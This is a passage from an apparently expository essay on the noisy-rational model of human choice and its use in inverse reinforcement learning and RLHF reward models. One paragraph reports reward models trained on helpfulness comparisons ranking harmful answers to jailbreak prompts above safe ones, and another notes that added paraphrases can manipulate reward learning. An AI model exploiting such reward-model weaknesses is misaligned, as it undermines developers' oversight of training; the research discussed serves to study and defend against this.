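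They also set β themselves rather than fitting it to the players. A fitted β can hardly do worse than random guessing on the data used to fit it, since β = 0 is random guessing. However, they had already chosen the highest noise level at which the simulated player still earned a reasonable score. With more noise, its score fell almost to zero, whereas real players do deliver soup. Independent slips do not seem to easily explain players who are competent overall but keep making the same mistake.

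The policy version is harder to compute than the standard one. Laidlaw and Dragan had to sample 50,000 policies and train another network on the resulting games. They also had to choose how consistent the model assumes people are, and assuming less consistency made its predictions worse. They then trained artificial partners on each model and paired them with an imitation of a human player. Partners based on the policy version did better in every kitchen than those based on the noisy-rational model, which tended to do poorly.

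Consistency alone doesn't show whether a deviation is an error or a preference, since the commuter could keep taking route A out of habit or because they like the view.

### How far ahead people look

Most sequential versions of the model assume that people plan to the end of the task. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with limited planning in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their method learns one reward function together with several planners. Each planner adds up rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the value of everything after them. Another network sets the weight of each planner in each situation.

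They tested it on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated motorway, using only episodes kept out of the training data. The table gives the share of actions each model predicted correctly from five possible actions.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
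| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The two mixtures have the same number of parameters, so the gain of 3 to 4 percentage points between them must come from letting depth vary with the situation. Training takes 4.0 to 4.4 times as much computing time per round as the standard method. Plain imitation is still better at predicting the next action, and on the motorway a simple rule based on time to collision did just as well as imitation.

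The predicted probabilities are less impressive than the accuracy. Kim and colleagues also report the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what people did, where lower is better. A model that gave each of the five actions a probability of one fifth would score 1.61. The standard method scored 15.7 on the road and 4.4 on the motorway, so it must have given many ordinary human actions a probability near zero. The new method scored 1.58 and 1.51, barely better than uniform guessing, while imitation scored 0.95 and 0.62. Including noise in the formula evidently does not guarantee that a trained model will have a realistic amount of it.

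The better account of planning made little difference to the inferred rewards. On average, the rewards from the new method and the standard one correlated at about 0.75 on the road and 0.86 on the motorway, not far from the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. Nobody knows what the participants wanted, so this agreement doesn't show that either set of rewards is right.

Even where the standard approach works well, the model may not need to plan to the end. Kim and colleagues note that in the Google Maps research, a planner looking ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one with an infinite horizon.

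### How people judge one another

Even if people are not noisily rational, they might still assume that others are. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum argued in 2009 that people infer someone's goal by assuming the person plans more or less rationally and then working backwards from the person's actions. This is a claim about observers, so evidence about how people choose cannot refute it.

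*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Alan Jern and co-workers published in 2017. Participants saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked the choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For instance, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. The participants' ranking correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from Bayesian inference using the noisy-rational formula. With electric shocks in place of sweets, the correlation was 0.90 or higher.

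That fit is far better than any in the data on how people choose. But the task mostly tests whether observers consider what the chooser gave up. A model with much less noise, or noise of another shape, would probably produce a similar ranking, so the result supports the assumption of rationality more than it supports the exponential.

Liu and colleagues then gave five language models the gambles from choices13k and asked what a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value. The correlation for people's actual choices was 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions matched neither people nor the rule very well. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

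The correlation of 0.48 is evidence against perfect maximisation of expected value, which is a much stronger claim than noisy rationality. Noisy-rational people who valued money at face value would also fall well short of a perfect correlation, because they would often choose the worse of two similar gambles. The payment rule's limit on losses may lower the correlation further. The expected-value rule predicts how many people choose each gamble with a mean squared error of 0.258, more than ten times that of the noisy-rational model with a learned utility curve.

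GPT-4o and human observers drew nearly the same conclusions from other people's choices on the sweets task, with a correlation of 0.97 between their rankings. It is less certain whether humans also overestimate how rational others will be about gambles, because Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the choices in choices13k. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they themselves are.

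If people are also biased towards assuming that others are rational, human approval is a poor check on a system that infers preferences by making that assumption, because reviewers may find the system's mistaken conclusions natural.

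## What justifies the model as an engineering assumption

An engineer who accepts that the noisy-rational model fits people imperfectly can still have reasons to build it into a system. Some of these reasons hold regardless of how people behave, but others depend on assumptions about people.

### Assuming as little as possible

Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. They assume that, over many choices from the same menu, a person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. They select the one with the highest entropy, since a modeller who knows only ε has no grounds for assuming anything more specific.

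The problem is then to find the probabilities p(c) that maximise

−Σ p(c) log p(c),

given that they add up to one and that the average reward, Σ p(c) R(c), equals the best reward minus ε. The standard method for maximising under constraints attaches a multiplier to each condition. If β is the multiplier for the reward condition, then at the maximum every option satisfies

log p(c) = β × R(c) + constant,

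which is the noisy-rational formula. The size of ε determines β. With no shortfall β is infinite, and with the shortfall of somebody who chooses at random it is 0. Anyone who does even worse than that has a negative β.

Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person's choices fall short of the best option by 0.5 on average. Someone who splits their choices evenly between the two better options has this average shortfall, and so does someone who picks the best option 75% of the time and the worst 25%. Of all the patterns with this shortfall, the one with the highest entropy gives the three options probabilities of about 62%, 27% and 12%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.83.

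This pattern is a safe prediction if a modeller scores predictions by average negative log probability (lower is better), as Kim and colleagues did. The 62/27/12 prediction scores 0.90 for both of the people just described and for anyone else with the same shortfall. No other prediction guarantees a score that good for all of them. Predicting an even split between the top two options, for example, would score 0.69 if that was right, but infinity as soon as somebody picked the worst one.

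So the spread of the probabilities represents the modeller's ignorance, and the argument works even if nobody's choices follow the formula. But the exponential form comes from holding the average reward fixed. If the modeller instead knew how often the person missed the best option, the highest-entropy pattern would divide those misses equally among the other options, giving 62%, 19% and 19%. Entropy also depends on how the modeller lists the options, so two identical buses count as two options. And with only two options of unequal value, the average shortfall determines both probabilities without any need to maximise entropy.

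The argument also deals with one menu at a time, so it doesn't justify using the same β for different menus. Suppose a person's average shortfall is always 0.27. If two options differ by 1, β is 1, as in the earlier examples. If they differ by 4, β is 0.66. If they differ by only 0.5, the person must pick the worse option 54% of the time, which requires a negative β. Using one β across menus therefore needs further justification, such as evidence that people's error rates change with the stakes as the formula predicts.

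### Smooth likelihoods

Much of the model's appeal is computational. The logarithm of the probability of an observed choice is

log P(c) = β × R(c) − log Σ exp(β × R(c′)),

where the sum runs over everything on the menu. This varies smoothly with the rewards, so a computer can work out how a small change to the reward function would affect the fit, and improve it step by step. Each step raises the reward of the chosen option and lowers the others, by an amount that depends on how surprising the choice was. With two options, a choice that had a predicted probability of 5% has 19 times the effect of one that had 95%. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the fit has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. Neural networks lose that guarantee, although the same procedure still trains them.

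The formula also gives every possible choice a nonzero probability, so a single slip cannot rule out the true reward function. If somebody picks A over B nine times and B over A once, fitting the model with β = 1 gives A a reward 2.2 higher than B's.

These are good reasons for assuming some kind of smooth noise, but Thurstone's normal noise has the same advantages. A probability above zero can also be very small. With β at 10 and a gap of 1, the model predicts that a person will choose the worse option about once in 22,000 choices. A designer who sees someone choose the worse option twice in an afternoon should probably doubt the model.

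### β as confidence in the model

The same doubt can arise while a robot is running. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, consider a small drone that has to cross a room where somebody is walking. The drone's model assumes that the person wants to reach a known goal by the shortest route. Fisac and colleagues motivate this model with evidence from economics and cognitive science that people roughly maximise utility, but they reinterpret β as "model confidence", a measure of how well the model explains the person's current movements.

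The drone starts with a range of β values and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step the person takes. In a simplified version with two values, 0.05 and 10, the person can step towards the goal or away from it, and the difference in reward is 1. A step towards the goal has a probability of 51% under the low value and almost 100% under the high one, so it roughly doubles the odds in favour of high confidence. Ten such steps raise the odds from even to about 800 to 1. A step away has a probability of 49% under the low value and about 1 in 22,000 under the high one, so a single step away after those ten shifts the odds to 13 to 1 in favour of low confidence. The drone's confidence therefore falls much faster than it rises, which is sensible for something that flies near people.

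The real system uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, so confidence can recover. It predicts where the person might be at each future moment and rejects any route with an estimated collision probability above 1%. When β is low, the predictions spread out and the drone plans a wider detour.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulation. They compared the adjustable β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the drone knew the goal and the floor was clear, all three versions did about equally well. In another set of walks, people stepped round a coffee spill missing from the drone's model. The version with an adjustable β almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which came closer to the person. When people walked on to a goal the drone did not know about, the three versions kept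 similar distances, but the adjustable one was several seconds faster.

Surprisingly, the drone with the lowest confidence came too close in the spill test. This may be because even a β near zero gives a definite prediction, that the person will step in random directions and so stay roughly in place. A drone that plans on this basis may not allow for somebody walking steadily past a puddle. The comparison does not show how well a moderate fixed value would have done, since 0.05 and 10 are both extreme.

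The engineering purpose is even more explicit in a later paper, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), where the designer sets the lowest β according to how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against when its model is failing. The designer is choosing how cautious the robot should be, so the value can't be wrong as a claim about people.

Reading β as confidence requires a fixed reward scale, because choices determine only the product of the two. Here the scale is distance walked. The reading also works best when the system only has to predict. The drone can't infer from a drop in β whether the person is drunk or avoiding spilled coffee, but it should keep its distance either way. The reading is less useful for a system meant to learn what the person cares about. Lower confidence keeps the system from drawing a strong conclusion from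 a strange step, but it doesn't show that the person dislikes walking through coffee.

### Axioms for artificial agents

Pitis derives the formula from axioms, which here means conditions that a designer may want an artificial agent to meet. He separates chance, which is what the environment does to the agent, from choice, which is what the agent does itself. For chance he keeps the usual axioms of expected utility, under which a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes, and adds that the agent's plans must stay consistent over time. For choice he adds four conditions:

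- The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and not on the rest of the menu.
- Better actions are more likely than worse ones.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Improving an action never makes the menu worth less.

Pitis proves that, with three or more actions, an agent meets these conditions only if it follows the noisy-rational formula for some positive β and values each menu at (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q), where Q is the value of each action. These menu values are the "soft" values of the maximum causal entropy model. The exponential comes from the odds condition, by the argument about sums and products given earlier, and the menu values come from the condition about removing actions.

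For the earlier menu with options worth 1 and 0 and β = 1, this value is again 1.31. It exceeds the average reward of 0.73 by 0.58, the entropy of the agent's policy, which Pitis interprets as a premium for being able to choose instead of having an outcome imposed. Removing the worse action lowers the menu's value to 1, a loss of 0.31, and the agent picks that action with probability 1 − exp(−0.31), or 27%. Removing the better action lowers the value to 0, a loss of 1.31, and the agent picks that action with probability 1 − exp(−1.31), or 73%.

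Pitis says he uses these axioms prescriptively, whereas Luce wanted to model human choice. A designer can program an agent to obey the axioms but can't do the same for people, and the similarity and attraction effects show that people violate the odds condition. For a system that has to interpret human behaviour, the theorem therefore proves only that the formula would be right if people met conditions they are known not to meet.

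Even machines need not satisfy the axioms, and Thompson sampling, a well-known exploration method, does not. It picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given what the agent has learned so far. In an example from Pitis, the agent is three times as likely to pick one action as another, but only twice as likely once a third becomes available. Pitis also proves that an agent's actual return never falls as β rises, so the randomness needs some other justification, such as exploration. He acknowledges that the axioms assume the value of choice rather than explain it.

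Pitis also lists derivations of the same formula from psychology, economics and information theory, and treats their convergence as evidence that the formula is structurally important. But three of these derivations assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so their agreement adds little support for using the formula to model people whose choices violate IIA.

### How language models learn from comparisons

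Developers have trained many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. A neural network called a reward model learns to score responses from these choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses without straying too far from its original behaviour. The training of the reward model minimises

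−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the noisy-rational formula for two options with β absorbed into the scale of r. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of loss but has no separate reward model. It calculates a response's reward from how much more probable training has made that response.

With two options, neither entropy nor Pitis's axioms determine the formula's exponential form. The main reasons to use it are its convenience and what the fit produces when annotators don't follow the model.

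*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that fitting the model to the sequential behaviour of someone who follows another rule still produces a well-defined reward, but it may differ from that person's actual reward. Comparisons between pairs constrain the fit more than a single menu does. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but their rewards have only nine independent differences, so the model usually cannot match every choice percentage.

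If each response has its own freely adjustable reward, the best fit predicts as many wins for each response as it had in the data. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes a 1988 result that, among models which give each item a strength and match the observed win totals, Bradley-Terry makes the data most probable.

Suppose annotators compare three responses, each pair equally often, with these results:

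| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5% |
| C | 45% | 20% | – | 32.5% |

A majority of annotators prefers A to B and to C. But the fitted rewards are about 0.84 for B, 0.63 for A and 0 for C, so a chatbot trained on them would favour B. The fitted model also predicts that 55% of annotators will choose B over A, when in fact 55% choose A. More data of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty in the fitted rewards without correcting this error.

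Figures like these could arise if A is a careful answer whose merits are easy to miss, while C has a flaw that stands out next to B. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) constructs a similar case, where limited attention makes the fit rank the best of three items below another, even though people favour the better item in every pair. It also shows that, when preferences are weak, the fit approximates a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it.

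Whoever chooses which pairs to show therefore influences the reward. In the table's example, if annotators compared A with B more than two and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, A would rank first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

### What the fit computes when annotators differ

The last column of the table is known as the Borda count, after a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda counts, regardless of what produced the choices. This is because the fit matches each response's predicted number of wins to its actual number. Predicted wins rise with reward, so a response that wins more often must get a higher reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) and *Strategic Candidacy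 in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) both restate the theorem. The second paper, which concerns public rankings of language models, warns that the result may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues focus on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid scheme for students from poorer families.

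Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of reward when the chatbot mentions the grant and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 on average, but 80% of the comparisons go against it, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is 1.39 lower than for leaving it out. If the poorer students gained only 2 units, the average value would be −0.4 but the comparisons would be the same, so no method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

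They also prove that the fit generally puts the responses in the right order if hidden context adds independent noise to each response's reward, with the same distribution for every response. The noise can be normal or uniform, so the order can be right even if the exponential formula is false. But the Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because opinions vary far more about the grant than about most other advice.

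They then tested how much hidden context matters in a public data set. Half of its comparisons were about which response was more helpful, and the other half about which was less harmful. The test used "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts. A model trained on the harmlessness half did so for only 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts.

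Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that learns a distribution of rewards for each response. When they scored responses by the pessimistic end of this distribution, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without the pessimistic scoring the rate was 32%, so learning a distribution didn't help by itself.

Another approach is to ask annotators for more information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for having annotators compare three responses when the annotators differ in ways developers cannot see.

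### Near-duplicate responses

Longer menus create another problem, because responses to the same prompt often resemble one another. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) imagine that 60% of annotators prefer one kind of response, 40% prefer another, and all are indifferent between responses of their preferred kind. If annotators choose among two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the majority splits its choices and the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. Fitting the noisy-rational formula to these shares ranks the minority's response best, by 0.29. If annotators had instead compared one response of each kind, the fit would have favoured the popular kind.

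The problem gets worse as the chatbot improves. If the chatbot produces the popular kind of response 80% of the time, a formula derived by Xu and colleagues implies that more than 60% of annotators must prefer that kind for it to earn the higher reward with three responses per query, and more than 66% with four. If the chatbot produces the popular kind 90% of the time, the threshold with four responses is 71%.

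Xu and colleagues also tried this with real text, using a prompt that asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers, and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. When each query contained one answer from each model, the reward model almost always scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each query contained three GPT-4 answers and one from GPT-3.5, the reward model favoured GPT-3.5's answers and predicted the annotators' preferences in new pairs worse than a coin flip. The experiment used a single prompt and no human annotators, but it confirms that a neural network doesn't avoid the problem by recognising that the answers are similar.

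Pitis describes this finding as a general fault of Bradley-Terry reward models, but in Xu and colleagues' analysis, standard reward learning and DPO fail in this way only when queries contain three or more responses. Some other methods fail even with pairs. One of them, inclusive learning, is meant to produce each kind of response as often as people prefer it, and uses the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward. If there are 10 possible responses of the popular kind and 100 of the other, the trained model produces the popular kind only 13% of the time, instead of the intended 60%. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because a long answer can be worded in more ways than a short one.

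Standard reward learning from pairs is safe in their example because there are only two kinds of response, so every informative comparison has the same 60/40 split. It is not safe in general. In the table above, B comes first when there is one copy of each response. If the pool contained five near-copies of B, each would win 54% of its comparisons, because most would be against A or other copies of B. A would then come first, winning 55%.

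*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) argues that reward learning should be insensitive to such copies, a requirement it adapts from voting theory. Otherwise, developers who add responses to a data set have to check whether the new responses resemble old ones, and anyone who can add paraphrases can manipulate the result.

### When the right order is enough

Many of these problems would matter less if a reward model only had to put responses in the right order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) defends this weaker standard, which it calls order consistency. It shows that Bradley-Terry meets the standard, but an ordinary classifier trained to predict which response wins can also meet it. The paper compares such alternatives in more than 12,000 experimental setups.

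The argument works well for a chatbot that writes twenty responses and returns the one with the highest score. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which response the chatbot returns, so it doesn't matter whether annotators' noise is exponential or normal.

Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the rewards. Under the usual penalty for diverging from the original model, the ideal trained chatbot gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. If three responses were equally likely at first and λ is 1, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give the best response a probability of 67%. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give it more than 99.9%, although the order is the same.

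The design argument also requires the order to be correct to begin with, which depends on facts about the annotators. They do not have to follow the noisy-rational formula, but something like the condition of equally distributed noise has to hold, and the developers have to choose the pairs sensibly.

Annotators may also be judging something different from what the developers assume. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider an annotator who compares two clips of a self-driving car, one taking a short road along a cliff edge and the other a longer road inland. The standard model for comparing clips puts each clip's total reward into the exponential formula. Another version uses how good each action would be if the car drove perfectly afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues propose a third, in which the annotator considers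 how well they believe this particular car will drive.

All of these models use the same exponential, so changing the noise would not fix choosing the wrong model. If the annotator expects perfect driving and prefers the cliff road, training may produce a car that takes the cliff road and falls off. In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues found that simple interventions to change participants' beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In separate simulations, annotators who assumed the agent would act perfectly often produced worse results than those with more realistic expectations.

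This gives developers an option that a psychologist testing the model would not want. They can bring annotators' answers closer to what the system needs by showing them how capable the agent really is before asking for comparisons.

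## What can be recovered when the model is true and when it is slightly wrong

Even if the noisy-rational model is exactly true of someone, and an observer knows how often they take every action in every situation, the observer can't work out a unique reward function. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. One reason is that the observer can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices. When choices come in sequences, much more than the scale is left undetermined.

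### Potential shaping

A commuter can go from home directly to the office, which is worth 2 to them, or go to a café first. The café is worth nothing in itself, but from there they can continue by bus, which is worth 3, or on foot, which is worth 1. There is no discounting and β is 1. The best trip through the café is worth 3, one more than going directly, so under the action-value version of the model they go to the café 73% of the time. Once there, they take the bus 88% of the time.

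Suppose arriving at the café is now worth 5 more and both ways of leaving it are worth 5 less, so that going to the café is worth 5, the bus −2 and walking −4. Going to the café and then taking the bus still adds up to 3, and the bus still beats walking by 2, so every choice has the same probability as before. Nobody can tell from the choices alone whether this person enjoys the bus ride or loves the café and hates leaving it.

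This change is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. In general, choose any number Φ(s) for each state s and set

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The person collects an extra γΦ on reaching a state and pays Φ on leaving it. Over a complete trajectory these terms cancel, apart from the −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. In the example, Φ is 5 for the café and 0 everywhere else.

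With 1,000 states and five actions in each, there are 5,000 rewards to find. The observer has only 4,000 independent choice probabilities, because the five in each state must add up to one. That leaves 1,000 undetermined numbers, the potentials, one for each state.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives every reward function that explains the behaviour under the maximum causal entropy model with β = 1. For any choice of values for the states at each time, exactly one reward function explains the behaviour and gives the states those values. The reward of an action is the logarithm of its probability, plus the value of the current state, minus the discounted average value of the next state. They illustrate the ambiguity with a person who moves from A to B, who may like B or may dislike A.

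Chance adds another ambiguity, because predicted behaviour depends only on an action's average reward over its possible outcomes. Suppose a raffle ticket wins half the time. A reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing has the same average as a reward of 0 for winning and 1 for losing, so both predict the same ticket sales. Outcomes that never happen can be given any reward without changing the predictions.

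### Harmless in the same environment, but not in a new one

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when you can turn one into the other by some combination of potential shaping, moving reward between the outcomes of an action without changing its average, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number. The action-value and maximum causal entropy models leave open only changes of these kinds. So if the model is true and a machine will act in the environment where the observer watched the person, the ambiguity does no harm. Any reward function that fits will give the machine the right best policy, and the right second-best policy if the best is unavailable, wherever the machine starts.

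The ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose a flood closes the road beyond the café, so anyone who goes there has to end their trip there. With the original rewards, the café is worth 0 and the direct route 2, so the traveller now visits the café only 12% of the time. With the shaped rewards, the café is worth 5, and the model predicts 95%. Similarly, if the raffle ticket starts winning 90% of the time, one reward function makes it worth 0.9 and the other 0.1.

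Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard models can guarantee finding the best policy after an arbitrary change in the dynamics or the discount factor, even if the model of the person is correct. This weakens one of the main arguments for reward learning, because engineers usually infer a reward function to find out what a machine should do in a different setting. If they only wanted the machine to repeat what people do in the same setting, they could train it to copy them.

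Extra assumptions about the reward can help. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and co-workers, who disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot failed completely with a reward learned by a common imitation method, because that reward depended on the robot's original dynamics. The method developed by Fu's team learns the potential terms separately and discards them, and the robot learned a new way to crawl with the remaining reward. The method provably recovers the right reward, up to a constant, if the outcomes of actions are certain and the reward depends only on the state. The traveller's reward also depends on whether they take the bus, so the proof would not apply to them.

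### Normalisations are choices

Economists usually get a unique set of rewards by fixing the reward of one action in each state, often at zero. This supplies the one number per state that observed behaviour can't determine. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can lead to wrong predictions about new situations.

In the traveller example, one economist might assign zero reward to the direct route at home and to walking at the café. Another might assign zero reward to the bus at the café instead of to walking. The table shows the rewards each would infer, next to the original and shaped rewards.

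| | Original | Shaped | Direct and walking set to 0 | Direct and bus set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to office directly | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Home to café | 0 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Café to office by bus | 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Café to office on foot | 1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Visits to café now | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Visits to café after the flood | 12% | 95% | 27% | 73% |

The two economists use the same model of the traveller, and both fit the same data perfectly. One predicts that café visits will fall sharply after the flood and the other predicts no change, but neither predicts the true figure of 12%.

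Some predictions don't depend on the normalisation. If a cheaper fare raises the reward of the bus by 1, the prediction in all four columns is that café visits will rise to 88%. The predictions agree because the change has a known size and doesn't affect the dynamics. They would differ if the reward of the bus were doubled, since that reward is 3 in one column and −2 in another. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 paper in which Myrto Kalouptsidi and co-workers showed that important classes of predictions are robust in this way, though others are sensitive to the normalisation.

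Researchers can also have a good reason for choosing a particular zero. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction readers in which the researchers set the reward for giving up on a series to zero. A reader who has stopped gets nothing more from the series, so this choice is easier to defend than setting the value of a bus ride to zero.

### Narrowing down the possibilities

Watching the same person in a different environment helps more than watching them longer in the old one. If the observer returned after the flood and saw the traveller go to the café 12% of the time, that would rule out every column of the table except the original. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. They assume that the noisy-rational model is true and that the person's reward is the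 same in both environments.

When no such experiment is possible, a modeller can choose among the candidate reward functions by assuming something about their structure. Shehab and colleagues consider people whose rewards may change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and works backwards, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour. They prove that this gives the smallest possible number of changes. The result is useful if a person's tastes change rarely, but if they drift a little every day, the algorithm may still produce an explanation with few changes, which will be wrong.

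An observer could also keep all the possible reward functions instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several imperfect demonstrators, without the exponential formula. Given a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible, the method keeps every reward function that respects all the limits.

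Suppose there are three options, with rewards that are at least 0 and add up to 1. One demonstrator always picks A and is within 0.1 of the best reward, and another always picks B and is within 0.2 of it. The observer can then rule out rewards of 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C, because B would be 0.8 below the best. Rewards of one third each can never be ruled out this way, because every choice would then be equally good.

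Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that little error remains if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the truly best behaviour and the declared limits are tight. They also show that the method works when no mixture comes close if, roughly, each seriously wrong reward function conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit. On some data sets that fully satisfy the closeness condition, a maximum-entropy estimate keeps a fixed error, even with a separate β for each demonstrator. The estimate tends to assign high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

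The guarantees depend on the declared limits being true, so someone has to know roughly how much reward a demonstrator loses before knowing what the rewards are. These limits are also a claim about people, though a less detailed one than the claim that their errors follow an exponential curve.

### People who are still learning what they like

Unlike the traveller, who knew what each route was worth to them, a new subscriber to a film service may not yet know whether they prefer thrillers or comedies. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* what an observer can infer from such a subscriber's choices without seeing how much they enjoyed each film.

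The first assumption is only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time. A very simple method then finds the best option by predicting that it is whatever the person chose last. The total loss from following these predictions is no greater than the person's own, apart from a small constant. But no method can always recover how much better the best option is. Someone who ends up watching only thrillers may find comedies slightly worse or unbearable, and the choices are the same either way.

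The observer can learn more if the person gradually settles into noisy-rational choice, because the person then keeps watching some comedies, and how many depends on the gap between the rewards. If β is known and the rewards have a fixed total, the observer can estimate the rewards by fitting the noisy-rational formula to the overall share of each kind of film.

Suppose thrillers are better by 1 and β is 1, but for the first 20 films the viewer thinks both kinds are equally good. The viewer chooses a thriller 50% of the time in this period and 73% afterwards. The gap estimated from the expected shares is 0.78 after 100 films. It rises to 0.98 after 1,000 films because the early period is then only 2% of the data.

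A person who keeps making mistakes can reveal more than one who stops, if the mistakes follow the formula. The result also requires the person's beliefs about their own rewards to become accurate. A viewer who decided after two bad comedies that they disliked the genre, and never corrected that opinion, would mislead the observer permanently. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether similar guarantees hold for some other measures of success, including how closely the observer could predict the person's eventual choice probabilities.

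### Two people choosing lunch

All of this assumes that the noisy-rational model is true of the person, at least eventually. The model is misspecified when it differs from the process that produced the data. Whether this matters depends heavily on how the two differ.

Suppose someone values salad over cake by 1, but at the counter an impulse adds 2 to the cake's appeal without making it any better for them. Cake is then ahead by 1, so with β at 1 they choose it 73% of the time. An observer who uses the noisy-rational model infers that cake is better. Changing β doesn't help, because under every positive β the model assigns the higher reward to the option the person chooses more often.

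More data can make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. If the observer compares "salad is better by 1" with "cake is better by 1", 73 choices of cake and 27 of salad give odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of cake, which is wrong.

Another person also values salad 1 above cake and has no such impulse, but chooses carelessly, with a β of 0.3, and so picks salad 57% of the time. Given enough choices, an observer who assumes that β is 1 infers that salad is better by 0.3, which understates the difference but gets the order right. The observer needs about 120 choices to have a 95% chance that most of them are salad.

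### Which errors a model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate turn this contrast into a general theory. Let f be the model that the observer assumes and g the process that really produces the behaviour. Each of them turns a reward function into a policy. If the person's true reward function is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward function that would produce the same policy under f. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g when four conditions hold:

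- f and g are different.
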